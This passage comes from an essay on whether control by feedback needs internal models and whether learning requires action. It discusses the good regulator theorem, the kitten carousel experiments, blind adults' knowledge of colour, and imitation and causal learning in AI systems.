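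The best agent centred itself under the object, moved back and forth so that its rays scanned the shape, and then either stayed put to catch it or moved away to avoid it. Beer looked for the moment of decision by replacing a falling circle with a diamond partway down. The agent treated the object as a diamond if the swap came early, but carried on as if the circle were still there if it came late. In between, the outcome depended on the details. Beer explained the catching and avoiding by the coupled motion of network, body and object, in which each movement changes the input before the network has settled. His analysis had no separate stage at which the agent identified the shape before acting.

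The network's internal states may still have carried information about the object. In *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks* (2013), Marstaller, Hintze and Adami evolved networks on a similar task with falling blocks and measured how much information the internal states carried about the surroundings beyond what the sensors were providing at the same moment. This quantity rose as the agents got better at the task. Agents that tell things apart by moving may therefore still need to retain something about what they have already scanned. The measure does not establish whether such a state can be correct or mistaken, as a representation must be, because that depends on how states get meaning.

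### A loop that runs on a computer

Wheeler argues that Beer's agents can be called non-computational even though they existed only in a computer program. A computer can also simulate a flowing liquid, and no one concludes from this that the liquid is computing where to go.

The comparison is less helpful for control than for liquids. Simulated water makes nothing wet, but a program that solves the governor's equation can regulate a real engine if it runs fast enough and someone connects it to a speed sensor and a motor on the valve. Van Gelder and Wheeler do not deny this. Wheeler writes that a computational solution to the governing problem is perfectly possible, and that the point concerns how Watt's device works. The device does not measure, calculate and act in separate steps, and nothing in it manipulates symbols.

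Whether the governor computes depends on how narrowly one defines "computing". It implements a mathematical function from engine speeds to valve settings, so one could call it an analog computer. Van Gelder accepted this but said that by "computing" he had meant the orderly manipulation of representations. In that narrow sense, he is right that the governor does not compute.

The same argument doesn't carry over easily to brains. The transistors in a digital computer also obey differential equations, and anyone who knew those equations could in principle predict the machine's behaviour without mentioning programs. So a successful dynamical description of a brain would not settle whether it computes, and neither would a successful simulation. Researchers would have to find out whether the brain has parts that work like stored symbols, for example by altering one such part and checking whether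 behaviour changes in the way its supposed new content predicts. The governor example can't settle this question about brains, because the governor's parts are all visible.

In *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997), the computer scientist Peter Wegner made the much stronger claim that interactive systems cannot be reduced to algorithms. A Turing machine receives all its input before it starts, works without further contact with the world, and stops when it has an answer. A driver, however, keeps encountering new bends and other cars during the drive, and what the other cars do depends partly on what the driver does.

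Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson, among others, rejected this conclusion. An interactive system can be described by two rules, one that gives its next internal state from its present state and latest input, and one that gives its action from its state. If a Turing machine can compute both rules, it can compute the system's response to any finite series of inputs by applying the rules repeatedly. Any further power has to come from outside the system, for example from a passenger who happens to call out the answers to a problem that no algorithm can solve. Wegner was right that driving needs a better description than "compute this output from that input", but this does not make driving uncomputable.

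### What Conant and Ashby proved

A more serious objection comes from inside cybernetics. Conant and Ashby claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) that control itself requires a model. They thought the result applied to the brain, which would have to model its environment to regulate efficiently for survival. If they had proved this, nobody could use control as an alternative to internal models.

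Their theorem concerns a system in which an event *S* occurs, a regulator makes a response *R*, and the two together produce an outcome *Z*. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Entropy measures how widely outcomes are spread, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. An optimal regulator makes it as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds the same way to the same event in the system.

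The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator, which minimizes the entropy of outcomes, sometimes responds to the same event in ways that lead to two different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common of the two would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower the entropy, which is impossible because the entropy was already at its minimum. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it could use just one of them without raising the entropy.

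This is far weaker than the slogan in the title. Suppose the regulator of the six-position dial can turn it back by any number of steps, and always turns it back by as many steps as the disturbance moved it forward. One might reasonably say that its responses mirror the disturbances. But suppose the regulator also has a brake that holds the dial at 0 whatever the disturbance. Applying the brake every time is just as successful, and "always brake" is also a function of the disturbance, since it assigns a response to each one. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the brake is therefore a model of the dial. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism, that a regulator with one constant response would qualify.

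The theorem has other gaps. It covers only the simplest optimal regulators, as Conant and Ashby acknowledged. A regulator that chose at random between two equally good brakes would be optimal without being a model. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a room that is always at 40 °C has zero entropy. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the regulator in the mathematics can respond directly to the true state of the system. A real regulator has to work out that state from its sensors, and a model would be useful for doing so.

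Conant and Ashby called regulation by error, or pure feedback, "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can act only after something has gone wrong. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by producing more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold that would cause the fall. Feedback theorists can accept this example, since it resembles the learned blink that PCT explains by a higher loop.

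### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham developed a more exact result in control engineering in the 1970s. People usually summarize it by saying that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, but *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory article, notes that every word of that summary needs qualification. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) state the claim more carefully in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of outside inputs contains a model of the system that produces those inputs, and can use the model to generate signals that counteract them.

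The simplest case is integral action, which removes the remaining error in the cursor task when the push is steady. An integrator with no input keeps its output constant, and the disturbance is also constant. In this very limited sense, the integrator is a model of steady pushes.

If the push instead swings smoothly between +10 and −10 mm, the integrator always lags behind. The cursor then swings by 10*w*/√(*K*² + *w*²) mm to each side, where *w* is the frequency of the push in radians per second. With *K* at 3 per second and *w* at 1, that is about 3.2 mm. A higher *K* reduces the swing but never removes it. To remove it, an engineer has to build an oscillator with the same frequency as the disturbance into the controller. The oscillator keeps producing the right counter-movement after the error has gone, which lets the feedback loop overcome the limit on cancelling a changing disturbance.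 Wonham (2018) describes the step from the integrator to signal generators like this oscillator as a generalisation from constant signals to any signal that a linear system can produce.

Such an oscillator is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model than Conant and Ashby's function is, because it runs ahead of the disturbance and can have the wrong frequency. But the internal model principle applies only to controllers that regulate perfectly, even when the properties of the controlled system change. The Watt governor always leaves an error that depends on the load, so it does not even need an integrator. If animals also get by with imperfect control, the principle does not show that they need internal models.

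### Models in the eye of the observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, and to agents that sense only part of their surroundings. In this version, however, an observer has to supply the model.

In Virgo and colleagues' set-up, an agent and an environment each have a state, and the pair changes from step to step. An observer picks a "good set" of pairs, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of pairs that the system never leaves once it has entered. The observer can then read each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the collection. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always change consistently with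 what the agent does and senses, as long as the agent may also forget things.

For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when it senses 24 °C and on when it senses 20 °C. The state "on" then occurs only with temperatures from 20 to 23 °C, and "off" only with temperatures from 21 to 24 °C. So an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24 °C. When the thermostat senses 24 °C and switches off, the belief attributed to it is true but less precise than what it has just sensed.

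Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that this can amount to very little. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so the theorem assigns it a belief that never changes. At the other extreme is a detective, whose states change in detail with each clue. Virgo and colleagues place Beer's agents somewhere between the two. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer should always begin by building a model.

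Their result removes the apparent conflict between the theorem and the robots, but it can't settle whether Herbert or a brain has representations in the sense that matters to this dispute. The beliefs are the collection of pairs described in another way, and a different observer could choose a different good set and get different beliefs. The theorem leaves open how closely an agent's internal states have to follow its surroundings for the interpretation to be worth having. Virgo and colleagues say much more remains to be worked out about this.

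### Agents with many goals

The governor, the thermostat and Herbert each have a single job. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many goals that each take several steps.

"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for anything from learned simulators to models that generate video. Richens and colleagues mean something exact: an estimate of the probability *P* that the environment moves from one given state to another when the agent takes a given action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change. They also assume that the agent is competent. For every goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals, its chance of success is at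 least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. It follows that someone who knows only how the agent would act can estimate each *P* with an error no greater than

√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.3 and the agent is optimal (*δ* = 0), the error is at most 0.2 for goals with 11 sub-goals and at most 0.065 for goals with 101. If the agent is only half as successful as it could be, the error for goals with 101 sub-goals is still at most 0.092.

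The proof relies on the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a lever turns on a light with probability 0.3. The agent has to pull it 100 times, and before it starts, it has to bet on whether the light will come on at most *r* times or more than *r* times. A competent agent bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is small and "at most *r*" when *r* is large, and an optimal agent switches at around 30. Someone who repeats the question with different values of *r* can find the switching point and infer the probability from it, without looking inside the agent.

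Short-sighted agents are exempt, because an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs to know which action is most likely to succeed but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of such an agent, even an optimal one, may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about competence. The recovered model's average error was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

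Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks, who had proposed that all intelligent behaviour could arise without explicit representations. The result is strong evidence against that general claim, but it doesn't apply to Herbert, which could not be given a new goal. The theorem also establishes less than a computationalist would like. As Richens and colleagues say, it shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. If a gigantic table listed the right action for every goal and every history, someone could recover the probabilities by looking up its entries about levers and lights, although nothing in the table would work like a map.

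No real agent could store such a table, and Wentworth's repair of the 1970 theorem suggests why this matters. In his version, information arrives in two batches, and the regulator can act only after the second. A ship's navigator, for example, might study the charts in the morning, have room for only a few notes, and learn the destination in the afternoon. If the regulator must keep as little information as possible, and the second batch could set enough different tasks, the shortest notes that still allow the best choice record exactly how probable each state of the system is, given the first batch. The regulator then contains a model of the system in the information it retains. The proof assumes a perfect regulator with the shortest possible notes, so it holds at best approximately for an animal. But the conditions it identifies, a limited memory and a task not yet known, are common.

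### What representations are for

In *Neural representation in active inference*, Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023) use active inference to argue that brains learn models to interact with the world, not only to understand it. They illustrate this with a simulated finger that starts out pointing straight up, controlled by an agent with a built-in expectation that the finger will be horizontal. The expectation pulls the agent's estimate of the angle away from the vertical, so the estimate conflicts with what the finger senses. The agent removes the conflict by moving the finger until it is horizontal.

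If the finger can't move, the estimate settles halfway between the real angle and the expected one. It is then wrong by 45°, but it is still doing what it should in the controller, because the error would drive the movement if the finger were free. So a state whose purpose is control need not be as accurate as possible, and someone who judged it only by its accuracy would misunderstand it.

Even supporters of active inference disagree about whether to call such states representations. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, argue that the models in the theory are control systems and not map-like representations. A map-like representation has a structure that resembles what it represents, and an agent can use it offline, when the thing itself is out of reach. Pezzulo and colleagues, who also include Friston, describe a range of models, some of which only support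 the cycle of sensing and acting, while others make planning and imagination possible. This seems the better description because it covers both the finger and the navigator.

Feedback can explain control without representation when the thing to be controlled is present and the task is fixed. The equation for the governor's arms, for example, leaves nothing for a representation to explain. Feedback is not enough when an agent has to keep information about something out of reach, for a purpose it may learn only later. In that case, feedback can at most explain why the agent has representations and why they cover some things and not others. Someone who carries a full glass across their own living room in the dark uses both feedback and representation. Their hand keeps the glass level by continuous correction, which requires no model of the water. Their path around the coffee table depends on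 where they remember it to be, so they will walk into it if somebody has moved it.

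## Does acting on the world teach what watching cannot?

Someone who finds their way around a coffee table in the dark may have put it there or may only have been told where it is. Many feedback theorists think this difference matters. They can appeal to the formal result that observation alone does not always determine what causes what.

Suppose a machine has two warning lamps, A and B. An observer watches them for months, writes 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and finds that

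P(A=1) = 0.5, P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9, P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.1

Both lamps are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each is on alone 5% of the time. Perhaps lamp A goes on and off at random and causes B to copy it nine times out of ten, or perhaps the roles are reversed. Both explanations predict exactly the same percentages, so more months of watching won't show which is right.

A technician can settle the matter by switching A on by hand. If A causes B, B will then be on with probability 0.9. If B causes A, the technician has only overridden A, and B is on with its usual probability of 0.5. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first kind of quantity P(B=1 | A=1), for what one expects on seeing that A is on, and the second P(B=1 | do(A=1)), for what one expects after making A come on. If the technician switches A on ten times and finds B on nine times, that result is about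 40 times as probable if A causes B as it is if B causes A. (A faulty power supply that drives both lamps would also fit the observations. To tell that from "B causes A", the technician has to switch B too.)

With more than two variables, observation can sometimes reveal the direction of causation through the pattern of correlations, though Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, note that it generally doesn't. More important for the dispute about minds, someone can learn from an intervention without carrying it out. Anyone who reads "switched A on ten times, B came on nine times" in the technician's log can draw the same conclusion as the technician. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about scientific papers, where experimental data are still the results of interventions when someone else reads them.

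The formal result therefore shows that somebody has to intervene, but not that the learner has to. A learner that can act has the advantage of choosing the test that would settle its own question, whereas a reader depends on the tests the technician happened to run and record.

The claim that understanding depends on action can mean that acting helps people learn, that nobody can learn without acting, or that acting is part of what understanding is. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, draw this distinction for perceptual learning and call these roles contextual, enabling and constitutive. Writers often cite the same experiments for all three claims, although an experiment that supports the first may not support the other two.

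### The kittens in the carousel

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known of these experiments in 1963. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and it pulled the other round as it did, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow step on one side and what looks like a long drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

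In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding had only made the passive kittens reluctant to move. They covered one eye at a time, so each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The same kitten passed the cliff test with the "walking" eye open and failed it with the "riding" eye open, which rules out a general reluctance to move.

Held had found something similar in people. In a 1958 experiment, he and Hein asked participants to mark where the corners of a square appeared to be, then let them look at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything sideways. Participants who moved the hand themselves learned to correct for the shift, but those who kept it still or had an experimenter move it did not. In later versions, people wore prisms while walking or while someone pushed them in a wheelchair, and only the walkers adapted.

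Held concluded from these results that self-produced movement is necessary for learning to perceive. But Bermejo and colleagues list seven studies from 1964 to 1979 that found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and two that found adaptation with no movement at all. Some critics proposed that people adapt to a prism by noticing that the hand appears to be in one place but feels as if it is in another. That mismatch is the same whoever moves the hand. By the late 1970s most researchers in the field thought that self-produced movement helps but isn't essential.

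The kitten experiment was particularly difficult to replicate. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had simply been paying less attention. They had some kittens that could not walk watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not. However, the kittens that watched the cars often moved their heads, which gave them information about depth because near things shift against far ones when the head moves. The study is good evidence that kittens can learn about depth without walking, but it can't show that they can do so without any movement of their own.

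The carousel deprived the passive kittens of practice. They could also move their legs, but these movements had no consistent relation to what they saw. In the 1970 experiments, kittens that had first ridden passively needed significantly more hours of walking than kittens that had always walked before they would stretch out a paw towards an approaching surface, possibly because they had to unlearn something. If so, the famous comparison is between useful and misleading feedback, and we can infer little from it about what an animal could learn from watching alone.

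Bermejo and colleagues blame some of the confusion on the words "active" and "passive". In their own study, blindfolded people learned to reach for a source of sound, either by exploring freely or with an experimenter moving their arm in a sling. The passive group's results varied widely. One member said afterwards that she had been practically asleep, while another had closely followed every movement of his arm. Grouping both as "passive" averages over a difference in attention that may matter more than who moved the arm.

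### Sensorimotor contingencies and seeing through the skin

Held's work appeals to enactivists because it fits their theory of what perceiving is. *Implications of Action-Oriented Paradigm Shifts in Cognitive Science* (Dominey, Prescott and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë published in 2001. It centres on the sensorimotor contingency, a rule for how sensations change when the perceiver moves. When someone walks towards a plate, its image on the retina grows. When they look left, the image slides to the right of their view, and when they tilt the plate, its outline narrows to an ellipse. According to O'Regan and Noë, seeing the plate is exploring it with practical mastery of such rules. They hold that activity in the visual part of the brain supports this skill but isn't by itself seeing.

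If the theory is right, a person should be able to "see" through an unusual sense organ as long as the right rules hold. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a device that turned the picture from a television camera into a pattern of vibrations from 400 points on the back of a chair. Blind people learned to recognise objects with it. Control of the camera seems to have mattered a great deal. People who aimed it themselves came to report things out in front of them, but when the camera stayed still they felt little more than a tickling on the back.

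Enactivists often cite such sensory substitution devices as support, but a moving camera also supplies more information than a still one. A better comparison would copy Held and Hein's carousel. A second person would sit in a second chair and receive exactly the vibrations that the first person's camera movements produced. If the second person learned less, the reason could be that they didn't control the camera or that they didn't know where it was pointing. Telling them in advance how the camera would move would tell these explanations apart.

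Bermejo and colleagues describe experiments in which Mark Wexler showed people moving patterns whose depth was ambiguous. The same pattern on the eye looked different depending on whether people had moved their own head, had been moved by an experimenter, or had pushed themselves along in a wheelchair. This is some evidence that the command to move affects what adults see. It is compatible with the enactive theory, but also with the simpler idea that the brain uses its own motor commands as one more source of information about where things are.

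Dominey and colleagues predict that people with diseases that impair movement, such as Parkinson's disease, should also have trouble perceiving and thinking, because they can use fewer sensorimotor contingencies. Finding such trouble would be weak evidence for this explanation, since a brain disease can also impair perception directly. People with healthy brains who have never been able to perform a particular kind of action would provide a better test.

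### Understanding actions one has never performed

According to motor simulation theories, an observer understands someone else's reach for a cup by covertly running the same movement in their own motor system. If that were necessary, people born without arms, or with very short ones and no hands, should be bad at understanding what hands do.

Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016). Across eight experiments, people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs perceived, anticipated, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as people with typical limbs, with some variation between individuals. Both groups also saw a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, except where the position ahead would have been awkward for a human body. Other researchers had taken this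 bias as a sign of simulation. The study included few people with this condition, but if the theory were right, none of them should have been able to do this.

In related research on language, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002 that people who read a sentence such as "Anna handed you the key" were quicker to judge that it made sense if they answered by moving a hand towards their body. For sentences about giving something away, they were quicker when they moved the hand away. This action-sentence compatibility effect became standard evidence that people understand language partly by preparing to act. Morey and colleagues (2022) repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with the analysis fixed in advance. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

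A null result of this size removes evidence that supporters of action-based theories had relied on. The motor system could still play a part in understanding language, which other methods might reveal. The result also doesn't address how people first learned the meaning of "hand".

### What blind people know about colours and animals

Colour is an even harder test than hand movements, because nobody can touch it or hear it. John Locke supposed that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might take "yellow" to be a kind of texture.

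Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, they counted how many people in each group had put the two together, then correlated the two groups' counts. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

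Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions instead, they should have done best on colour, which is the easiest to describe, but they did not. When sighted people explained their piles, they used short labels for colour that most of them agreed on ("black and white"), but long and varied ones for shape. Blind participants' mistakes also support the inference account. Half of them said that a hippo has fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 63% of them chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird, while 65% of sighted people chose the parrot. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said "skin" because the scales are so fine.

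Another possible reason colour came out so badly is that sighted people rarely mention that elephants are grey, because everyone they are talking to can see it. In a reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that the way sighted people talk is of little use for learning the typical colours of animals. On either explanation, blind people lacked a set of facts that they could learn quickly from a list.

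In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) investigated whether blind people understand colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. Both gave similar explanations, saying that bananas get their colour from what they are, stop signs need theirs to work, and cars come in whatever colour people like. The two groups also made similar judgements about invented objects, which nobody could have described to the blind participants beforehand. Such judgements require working out what would change if something else did, and the blind participants had learned to do this for colour without ever having seen any.

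### The reply that these people act in other ways

Defenders of the feedback account can say that everyone in these studies acted on the world. People without arms reach for things with their feet or mouth, and blind people walk, handle objects and talk.

The reply is a good one for shape, because people can learn shapes by touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study, asked blind and sighted people to express words in silent gestures. Blind people gestured as often as sighted people for things they could hold, such as a banana, but relatively less often for animals and for objects too large to handle. The details of what people knew about a thing apparently depended partly on what they had been able to do with it.

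*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* reviews imaging studies in which blind and sighted people both used brain areas known for visual processing. One might instead have expected blind people to store shapes in areas for touch and movement. The studies are weak evidence against the reply, because information that arrived by touch could still end up in an area that usually serves sight.

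The reply has to work differently for colour. A blind person can ask a friend whether two socks match, hear that they don't, and change one. This feedback loop passes through the friend's eyes, but the information about colour reaches the blind person as words. They can ask questions and be corrected, but a reply that relies on this loop gives up the claim that understanding colour requires one's own sensorimotor contact with it.

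A weaker claim remains, that a person who understands anything must have acted on something at some time. No human evidence, including that from blind people and people without arms, can refute this claim or give it much support, because every human being has kicked, cried and turned their head. Testing it would require a system whose makers can prevent it from acting while it learns.

### Why imitators drift off course

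Roboticists have long trained machines passively through behavioural cloning, which means recording what an expert does in each situation and training a network to do the same. This leaves the network poorly prepared for situations the expert rarely enters. A network that learns to steer from a good driver, for example, gets many views of the road from the middle of the lane and hardly any from the edge. When a small mistake eventually takes it near the edge, it has few examples of what to do there, so its next mistake is likely to be larger.

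If an imitator errs on one step in a hundred in familiar situations and never recovers from its first error, it will spend an average of about 37 steps off course in a 100-step run and about 114 in a 200-step run. If it could recover from each mistake within a step, those averages would be only 1 and 2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy that trains the learner on situations its own actions lead to. The learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner then trains on these corrections together with the earlier data before the next round. In a kart-racing game, extra laps by the expert did not help because they were all much alike. After fifteen rounds of correction, the learner stopped falling off the track.

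An older system complicates this apparent case of acting teaching what watching cannot. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a van from camera images. He shifted the recorded images sideways, so that the van seemed to be off-centre, and paired each with the steering that would bring it back. The network learned to recover without having driven the van itself. An imitator needs examples of recovery. Letting it act is an excellent way to get them, because its mistakes show which examples it lacks, but an engineer who can foresee those mistakes can supply the examples in advance.

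An imitator can also make the subtler mistake of treating its own action as evidence, which confuses doing with seeing. Suppose an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. An imitator that can't see the prize learns that the prize is always in the box that gets opened. It then picks a box at random and, going by its data, is certain that the prize is inside, although the probability is only 0.5. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a theoretical analysis of confusions like this in passively trained models by Ortega and colleagues, who conclude that expert demonstrations are in general not enough to train an imitator that has to adapt once it is on its own. The remedy Ortega and colleagues propose requires a teacher who responds during training.

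### Learning to experiment from a record of experiments

Lampinen and colleagues accept that watching has these limits but ask whether a passive learner could still pick up a way of finding things out. They compare such a learner to someone who reads a textbook full of past experiments and then performs new ones in a laboratory.

The simplest set-up has five variables, A to E, some of which affect others. The connections and their strengths change at random from one episode to the next. An expert program first sets each variable in turn and notes what happens to the rest. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and sets whichever variable will best achieve it. The learner was trained only to predict the expert's next action from records of these episodes, and it never acted during training.

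Lampinen and colleagues left certain connections out of the records. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, where the learner did act, D was the main influence on E. The learner couldn't treat this as a familiar problem with new labels, because each variable had its own action and its own fixed place in the input. It had to carry out the experiments, detect that changing D changed E, and use a connection that was absent from its training. It did so, and scored close to the best possible.

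The learner might also have scored well by following a crude rule, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E during its experiments. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with that rule, a slightly cleverer one, and two rules based only on correlations. The choices matched the expert's full causal strategy significantly better than they matched any of these rules. In a further experiment, with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The learner experimented on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that set before.

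This learner escaped the trap with the two boxes because everything its expert knew about the connections came from experiments whose results were also in the record. The learner could therefore reach the same conclusions from its own experiments. There is no reason to expect the same success when experts act on information missing from the record.

Explanations in words mattered in harder tasks. In one, the learner saw pictures of objects and had to find out whether shape, colour or texture decided which object earned a reward. In another version, the rewarded object was always unusual in all three respects during training, so the learner couldn't tell from the data which one counted. Learners that had to predict explanations about shape during training later chose by shape when the same object was no longer unusual in all three respects, and learners trained with explanations about texture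 chose by texture.

Finally, Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. They described the objects in words and put four worked examples in the prompt. Of the three features, only two, such as colour and shape, were ever decisive in the examples, and the third was decisive in the test. The model experimented and chose correctly, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had also searched for examples that worked well, so the result shows what such a model can do with good prompting but is little evidence of how it behaves without it.

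These experiments refute the claim that a learner has to act during training to acquire a general method for discovering causes. Action still mattered, because somebody performed the experiments in the record and the learner had to perform its own at test time. When Lampinen and colleagues let it only observe at that stage, it could not do the task properly. They also say that active learning is often more effective, that their causal structures were small and without cycles, and that the learner had an unlimited supply of flawless demonstrations. Success with five variables does not show that a model trained on internet text has learned to do research.

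Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good at enough long-term goals, its choices reveal how it expects its actions to turn out. Their theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained, so a passively trained agent that met the theorem's conditions would have as much of a world model, in that sense, as one that had learned everything by trial and error.

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) make a different argument for action, which is that current systems learn in the wrong order. Animals first build a model of their surroundings by acting, and humans attach language to that model, whereas many robot controllers start from a language model and add vision and movement afterwards. Their training is mostly passive, with a much shorter interactive stage at the end. Pezzulo and colleagues expect such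 systems to have trouble with continual learning and new tasks.

Their paper is a position paper and doesn't compare systems trained in the two orders. One of its examples also counts against the strong claim about learning by action. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about, providing something like the coordinates of a map. This activity can appear before the animal has any experience of navigating. Pezzulo and colleagues take this to mean that the map's structure is largely in place beforehand and that the animal's movements then align it with the world. If so, a good part of an animal's world model comes from its ancestors' lives rather than its own actions. That part is also a kind of inherited record, though it comes from natural selection rather than writing.

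### Could acting be part of understanding itself?

None of these results bears directly on the constitutive claim, which is that acting is part of perceiving or understanding. If that is true, a system that learned passively and gives all the right answers has learned something other than perceiving or understanding, however useful. This kind of claim is easy to accept for some things, such as dancing. Dancing is a way of moving, so moving is part of it rather than a cause that some other cause could replace.

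Bermejo and colleagues give two enactivist reasons for extending this to perceptual learning. The first is that learners explore new regularities by acting, which supports only the claim that action helps, or at most that it is necessary. The second is that an activity sets the standard by which a learner can tell success from failure. For example, a person wearing prisms finds out that something is wrong by reaching for a cup and missing it. This reason is more fundamental, since a learner with no standard has nothing to correct. But the passive learners of Lampinen and colleagues did have a standard during training, which was to match the expert. Enactivists would say that this standard belonged to the researchers, but that objection concerns whose goal it was rather than whether the learner moved.

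Defenders of the constitutive claim also tend to broaden it to cover difficult cases. Bermejo and colleagues count shifts of attention as activity, which lets them include patients with locked-in syndrome, who can barely move but can learn to control a computer through signals from the brain. That seems right for the patients, but by the same definition the kittens that watched toy cars and the man who attended closely to his arm in the sling were also active. Once nearly every alert learner counts as active, experiments that compare active with passive learners can neither support the claim nor count against it.

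It seems more plausible that the answer depends on what is being understood. Being able to ride a bicycle includes being able to stay upright on one, which no amount of reading provides. Understanding that lamp A causes lamp B to light is different. Someone who has read the technician's log can say what will happen if A is switched on, what will happen if B is switched on, and which switch to try if the log turns out to be wrong. The technician may have learned this faster and has probably noticed things the log leaves out. But if both give the same answers to every such question, it is hard to see what the reader has failed to understand about the lamps.

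## Does a feedback loop give a system goals?

Enactivists who say that a passive learner's standard belongs to the researchers need to explain when a standard or goal belongs to the system itself. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed an answer in 1943. They argued that a machine steered by negative feedback has a purpose in its own right, and called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

### The definition of 1943

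Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, because the air lifts the bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if signals from the goal correct it while it is under way. Teleological behaviour may also involve prediction. A cat that heads off a mouse makes a first-order prediction, of the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's.

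Under this scheme, a machine can be useful without being purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement doesn't work towards a final condition, and a gun can be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it keeps correcting its course based on the target's position.

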